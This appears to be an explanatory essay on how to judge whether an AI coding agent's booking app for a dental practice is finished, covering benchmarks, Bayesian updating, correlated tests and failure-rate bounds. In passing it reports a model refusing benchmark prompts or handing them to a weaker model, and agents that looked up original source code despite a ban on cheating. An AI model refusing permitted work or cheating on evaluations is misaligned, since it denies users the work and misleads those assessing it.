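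Even a recent score may partly reflect a different model's work. Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100 per cent fallback rate for it on ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 could therefore understate what the model can do.

Memory, by contrast, may inflate scores. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both use open-source programs, whose code the models have probably seen in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation and found that models solved some without such signs and failed others that had them, so memory can't explain the results by itself. Yang and colleagues made agents use a different programming language from the original, which should make copying from memory harder. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but rose by 4.2 per cent for each of the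 three GPT models. Memory might even help the dental practice, which needs a good calendar whether the agent invents it or remembers it. Relying on memory would be a problem only if the practice needed something unusual.

Agents can also look up the answer. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, mostly for finding the original source code. The judges disagreed so often that the researchers blocked internet access. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a later project that uses ProgramBench, includes a warning in its instructions that cheaters' logs will be posted to "an online wall of shame".

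Finally, researchers choose projects they can check. ProgramBench and MirrorCode need programs with repeatable output, and SWE-Clar leaves out jobs that depend on visual design. The Remote Labor Index includes design, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its projects are still well defined and fairly self-contained. The paper concludes that even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. A high score also would not mean that AI could finish a booking app whose owner changes the request twice and forgets to mention a requirement.

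### A starting estimate for the dental app

SWE-Clar is the closest match, but its jobs are smaller than the dental app, which has 20 must-haves. If the app were equivalent to four independent jobs with five must-haves each, Astra's success rate would fall from 67 per cent to about 20 per cent (0.67⁴). The actual rate should be higher, because failures tend to cluster and a booking app is a familiar kind of program.

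So if a strong agent has the practice's answers and reports that the app is done, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it is actually done is between one in five and two in three. If the agent worked from the two sentences alone, the chance is much lower, as it was for the SWE-Clar agents that had no client to question.

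## Combining the evidence into a decision

Before anyone had looked at the dental app, benchmark results put the chance that it was finished between one in five and two in three. The evaluator has to combine test results, browser sessions and code reviews into one decision. The order of the checks also matters, because an early failure can make the more time-consuming ones unnecessary.

### Which checks to do first

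A sensible rule is to choose the check with the best chance of finding a broken must-have per hour of work. Suppose one app in ten doesn't start, and checking this takes 10 minutes, while reading the code takes 10 hours and reveals a broken must-have in three apps out of ten. Trying to start the app then finds 20 times as many failures per hour.

Many failures are this crude. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked coding agents to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language they tried, 21 failed the acceptance tests. Twelve of the 21 never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and only four delivered one that gave wrong answers. The task had a detailed specification, so wrong answers would probably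 be more common with a two-sentence request.

For the dental app, the order might look like this:

| Order | Check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install the app on a clean machine and start it. | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Open it without signing in and look at what data the server sends. | 20 minutes |
| 3 | Run the visible and held-out tests, and repeat any failures by hand. | 2 hours |
| 4 | Compare the agent's closing report with its log. | 1 hour |
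| 5 | Use every feature on a computer and a phone, and check the stored data and the test mailbox. | Half a day |
| 6 | Disable the code behind the must-haves and rerun their tests. | Half a day |
| 7 | Watch a receptionist and three patients use the app. | 1 day |
| 8 | Review the riskiest code and request a small change. | 2 days |

The check without signing in comes early because it is quick and the fault it looks for is common. *Lovable-Apps* (KIberblick, 2026) reports on a study by the security firm Crissy Field of 34,545 database-connected apps built with the AI tool Lovable. Of these, 24,664 sent database entries to visitors who had not signed in, and 7,403 of those apps sent entries that included email addresses. Some of the data, such as a shop's prices, was surely meant to be public, but few people intend to publish their customers' email addresses.

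If the app doesn't start, the evaluator should return the project to the agent at once. After a subtler failure, it is better to finish the current check first, because returning the project once with three faults takes less work than returning it three times with one fault each. The code review can wait, since the agent is about to change the code.

### Four possible decisions

| Result | Decision | What the evaluator reports |
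|---|---|---|
| Every criterion holds. | Accept | The evidence for each criterion |
| Every must-have holds, but a desirable criterion fails. | Accept with listed defects | How to reproduce each defect |
| A must-have fails, and fails again by hand. | Return | The fault, but not the held-out test that found it |
| No must-have is known to fail, but the evaluator could not check one of them. | Undecided | What is missing and who can supply it |

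If one must-have fails and the evaluator could not check another, the evaluator still returns the app. An unchecked desirable criterion needs only a note in the list of defects.

Marking a requirement "undecided" keeps an evaluator from recording a missing result as a pass. For example, if the evaluator has no mailbox for testing the reminders, that requirement is undecided. The practice may decide to start without reminders, but the practice itself then has to remove them from the must-haves, and the evaluator should record the date and the reason.

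### Why must-haves are gates

An average treats all criteria as interchangeable, but a desirable feature such as a printable schedule doesn't make up for a fault that books two patients into the same appointment. An app that meets 17 of the 20 must-haves and nine of the 10 desirable criteria scores 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. Adding 20 more desirable features would raise the score to 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent, with three must-haves still unmet.

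*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, uses a similar rule. It counts a run as damaged if the agent breaks any service that worked before, no matter how many others still work. The benchmark labels a run a "dangerous success" if the new service works but an old one breaks. An agent that repairs the dental app's rescheduling but breaks its reminders would deserve the same label.

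The main objection to gates is that one mistaken check can reject a good app, but repeating each failure by hand catches most such mistakes. If the list of must-haves is too long, the evaluator will also reject apps that the practice would happily use. Shortening the list before the work starts is a better remedy than averaging the results, because an average would hide serious failures along with trivial ones.

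### How much a pass is worth

An app that has a confirmed failure of a must-have is unfinished, but an app that passes every check may be unfinished too. Bayes' rule, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence, gives the chance that an app that passes every check is finished.

Take 100 projects like the dental app and assume that 40 are finished, which is within the range that the benchmarks suggest. Suppose the held-out tests pass 90 per cent of finished projects and 20 per cent of unfinished ones. Then 36 finished projects and 12 unfinished ones pass, so the chance that a project with a pass is finished is

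36 / (36 + 12) = 75%.

For several sets of checks, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | finished) / P(pass | unfinished).

The odds that the project is finished start at 40 to 60, or 0.67 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the evaluator then adds browser testing with the same likelihood ratio and independent errors, a second pass raises the odds to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent.

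The starting estimate matters less as evidence accumulates. If the chance that the project is finished starts at one in five, passing the held-out tests raises it to 53 per cent, and passing both checks raises it to 84 per cent. If it starts at two in three, the figures are 90 and 98 per cent.

### Checks that share a blind spot

The rise from 75 to 93 per cent depends on browser testing catching 80 per cent of the 12 unfinished projects that the held-out tests missed. It may catch a smaller share of these than of unfinished projects in general, because their faults have already escaped one set of checks. If both sets of checks only try appointments that start at the same time, browser testing might pass nine of the 12 instead of two or three. The ratio is then 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and a pass raises the chance that the project is finished only from 75 to 78 per cent.

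The dental app's two original reminder tests had this problem. Both checked only for the label on the schedule, so the held-out test added almost no new evidence.

Tests are especially likely to repeat the code's mistakes when the same model wrote both. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by language models and asked five models to write tests. The models caught about 14 per cent of the faults when they wrote the tests after the faulty code in the same conversation, compared with 25 per cent when they saw only the task description. Seeing the code still made the tests worse when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or check their tests, and when the task description was vague.

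If a program has a 40 per cent chance of being correct before testing, and the agent's tests never fail a correct program, passing tests written in the same conversation raises that chance to only 44 per cent. Passing tests written from the description alone raises it to 47 per cent. The study used small programs, chose faults that were hard to find and tested no flagship models, so a current agent's tests probably catch more, but passing them is still weak evidence that the program is correct.

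Using a different model helps less than it would if models failed independently. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs that had passed their acceptance tests on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

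*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers also made shared mistakes, partly because they read ambiguous specifications in the same way. A two-sentence request leaves agents far more room for such shared misreadings.

Model judges share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge.

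Even having a person write the tests instead of a model may not remove a blind spot. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, analysed 14,320 tests generated by four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual ones. Human-written tests are known to have the same bias.

Checks that are only partly independent still have some value. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. An extra check can be more useful if it takes the right answer from a different source or looks for it in a different place. For example, a receptionist can supply the expected schedule, and a test can look in the mailbox instead of at a label.

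### What a clean result proves

The practice also wants to know how often the app will go wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that finding a failure shows that the software can fail, but not how often it will.

A random sample of real uses can put a limit on the failure rate. If the app fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent, randomly drawn uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

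*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Random uses without a failure | Approximate limit, 3/*n* | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations.

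All 48 interceptor programs had passed 200 random tests, which gives a limit of 1.5 per cent on the failure rate. In the million further tests, the worst program failed 1.05 per cent of the time, within the limit. But 21 of the 48 failed at least once, so passing 200 tests did not mean a program was free of faults.

The limit is also not a forecast. If an evaluator tries one app 60 times and another 300 times without a failure, the limits are 5 and 1 per cent, but that doesn't mean the first app is five times worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such upper limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire.

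This limit doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, even if all of them pass. The evaluator chose the 40 held-out tests to find particular faults, so they may include too many difficult cases and omit ordinary ones that nobody thought of. Their pass rate is therefore not an estimate of how often patients will succeed.

The evaluator can number last year's entries in the practice's paper diary, pick 60 at random and repeat those bookings in the app, including any later changes. This sample only covers what the diary records. Patients who book online may behave differently from those who phone, and the diary has no record of anyone pressing "Book" twice on a slow connection.

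A random sample of uses can easily miss rare faults. If root canals make up 2 per cent of bookings, there is a 30 per cent chance that 60 random bookings include none (0.98⁶⁰). The hand-picked tests are still necessary for such cases. They are even more important for privacy, because an intruder seeking other people's records will look for weaknesses that ordinary patients would never encounter.

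### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

When testing turns up problems, how often each one appears is evidence of how many remain undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to surveying species in a rainforest. A biologist who has seen many species only once can expect to find more new ones, but few common species are left to discover once every species has appeared many times.

The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. If testers have tried *n* inputs and seen *f*₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, then

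chance that the next input reveals new behaviour ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs, on software that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had reached 447 paths through the code exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. The time since the last discovery would have been misleading, because it dropped from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths were becoming rarer.

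If the testing tool can detect faults, the chance of new behaviour is also an upper limit on the chance of a new fault. But the estimate covers only inputs that the same fuzzer can produce. For example, if the fuzzer never sends two bookings at once, the estimate doesn't cover what happens when two patients book at the same time.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to people who try software before its release. Suppose patients make 200 trial bookings with the dental app. Five of them run into the same confusing message, and three others each run into a different problem. The chance that the next booking reveals a new kind of problem is about 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The calculation requires a record of every booking, including those that went well, and every encounter with a problem,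 so a list with one entry per bug is not enough.

The paper calls its estimate an upper bound, but that holds only on average. In one of its simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate was too low 47 per cent of the time. If no problem appears, the estimate is zero, so the evaluator should use 3/*n* instead.

Biologists also estimate the total number of species, and Böhme similarly estimates the total number of paths through a program, but this use is less well tested. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that researchers have had to check such totals mainly on small programs, because nobody knows the true total for a large one.

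### How much checking is enough

The right amount of checking depends on the harm that a false acceptance would do. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the app has the lower expected cost when the chance that it is finished is greater than

*A* / (*A* + *R*).

Here are two invented examples:

| | Prototype with invented patients | App with real patient records |
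|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false acceptance | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a false rejection | $500 | $500 |
| Required chance that it is finished | 29% | 98% |

With a starting chance of 40 per cent, the prototype is worth trying once the evaluator has started it and made a booking. It should also have a shorter list of must-haves than the app with real records. For that app, the 93 per cent from two independent passes is too low. Three passes would give just over 98 per cent, if the evaluator could find three independent sets of checks.

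The $20,000 may be too low, because the practice would bear only part of the harm. A patient whose medical records become public can't make them private again. widal's *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering* retells a case in which somebody used a coding agent to build a patient management system and imported real records. A developer named Tobias Brunner gained full access to every record in thirty minutes, because the database had no access control. The staff could have used that system every day without noticing the problem.

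A prototype can also easily become a live system. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes apps that anyone could open without signing in. Many were harmless, but one contained an intensive care patient's clinical briefing. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 151 healthcare leaders, 70 per cent of whom had found an AI-built tool that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. When accepting an app, the evaluator should therefore state what it is for. If the evaluator accepted it with invented patient data, they should make a new decision before anyone enters a real patient's details.

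The client can also reduce the harm instead of adding checks. If the practice starts with one dentist and keeps its paper diary for a month, a receptionist can catch a double booking before the patients arrive. The diary doesn't protect patients' records, so an outside security tester should still try to access them before the app goes live.

### The verdict on the dental app

As delivered, the app meets 17 of its 20 must-haves. It fails on double booking, rescheduling and reminders, so the evaluator returns it.

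The agent repairs all three faults. The evaluator writes new held-out tests for them, reruns the others and sends a hundred pairs of simultaneous bookings. A security tester tries to read another patient's appointments and fails. Finally, the evaluator draws 60 bookings not yet used for testing from last year's diary and follows each from the booking page to the reminder email, and all 60 succeed.

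The app now meets every must-have but still fails the desirable criterion about adding a treatment. The evaluator accepts it with that defect listed, for use by one dentist with the paper diary alongside. The acceptance can make these claims:

- This version of the app met all 20 must-haves in the checks listed.
- None of 60 randomly drawn bookings failed, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 5 per cent for bookings like those in the diary.

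The agent can't claim that the app has no bugs or that nobody can break into it. If the practice takes 400 online bookings a month, an upper limit of 5 per cent on the failure rate still allows 20 failures a month, although the true number may be close to zero. Another 240 random bookings without a failure would lower the limit to 1 per cent. If one of the 300 failed, the limit would be about 1.6 per cent, and the agent would have to fix the fault and restart the count on the repaired version.
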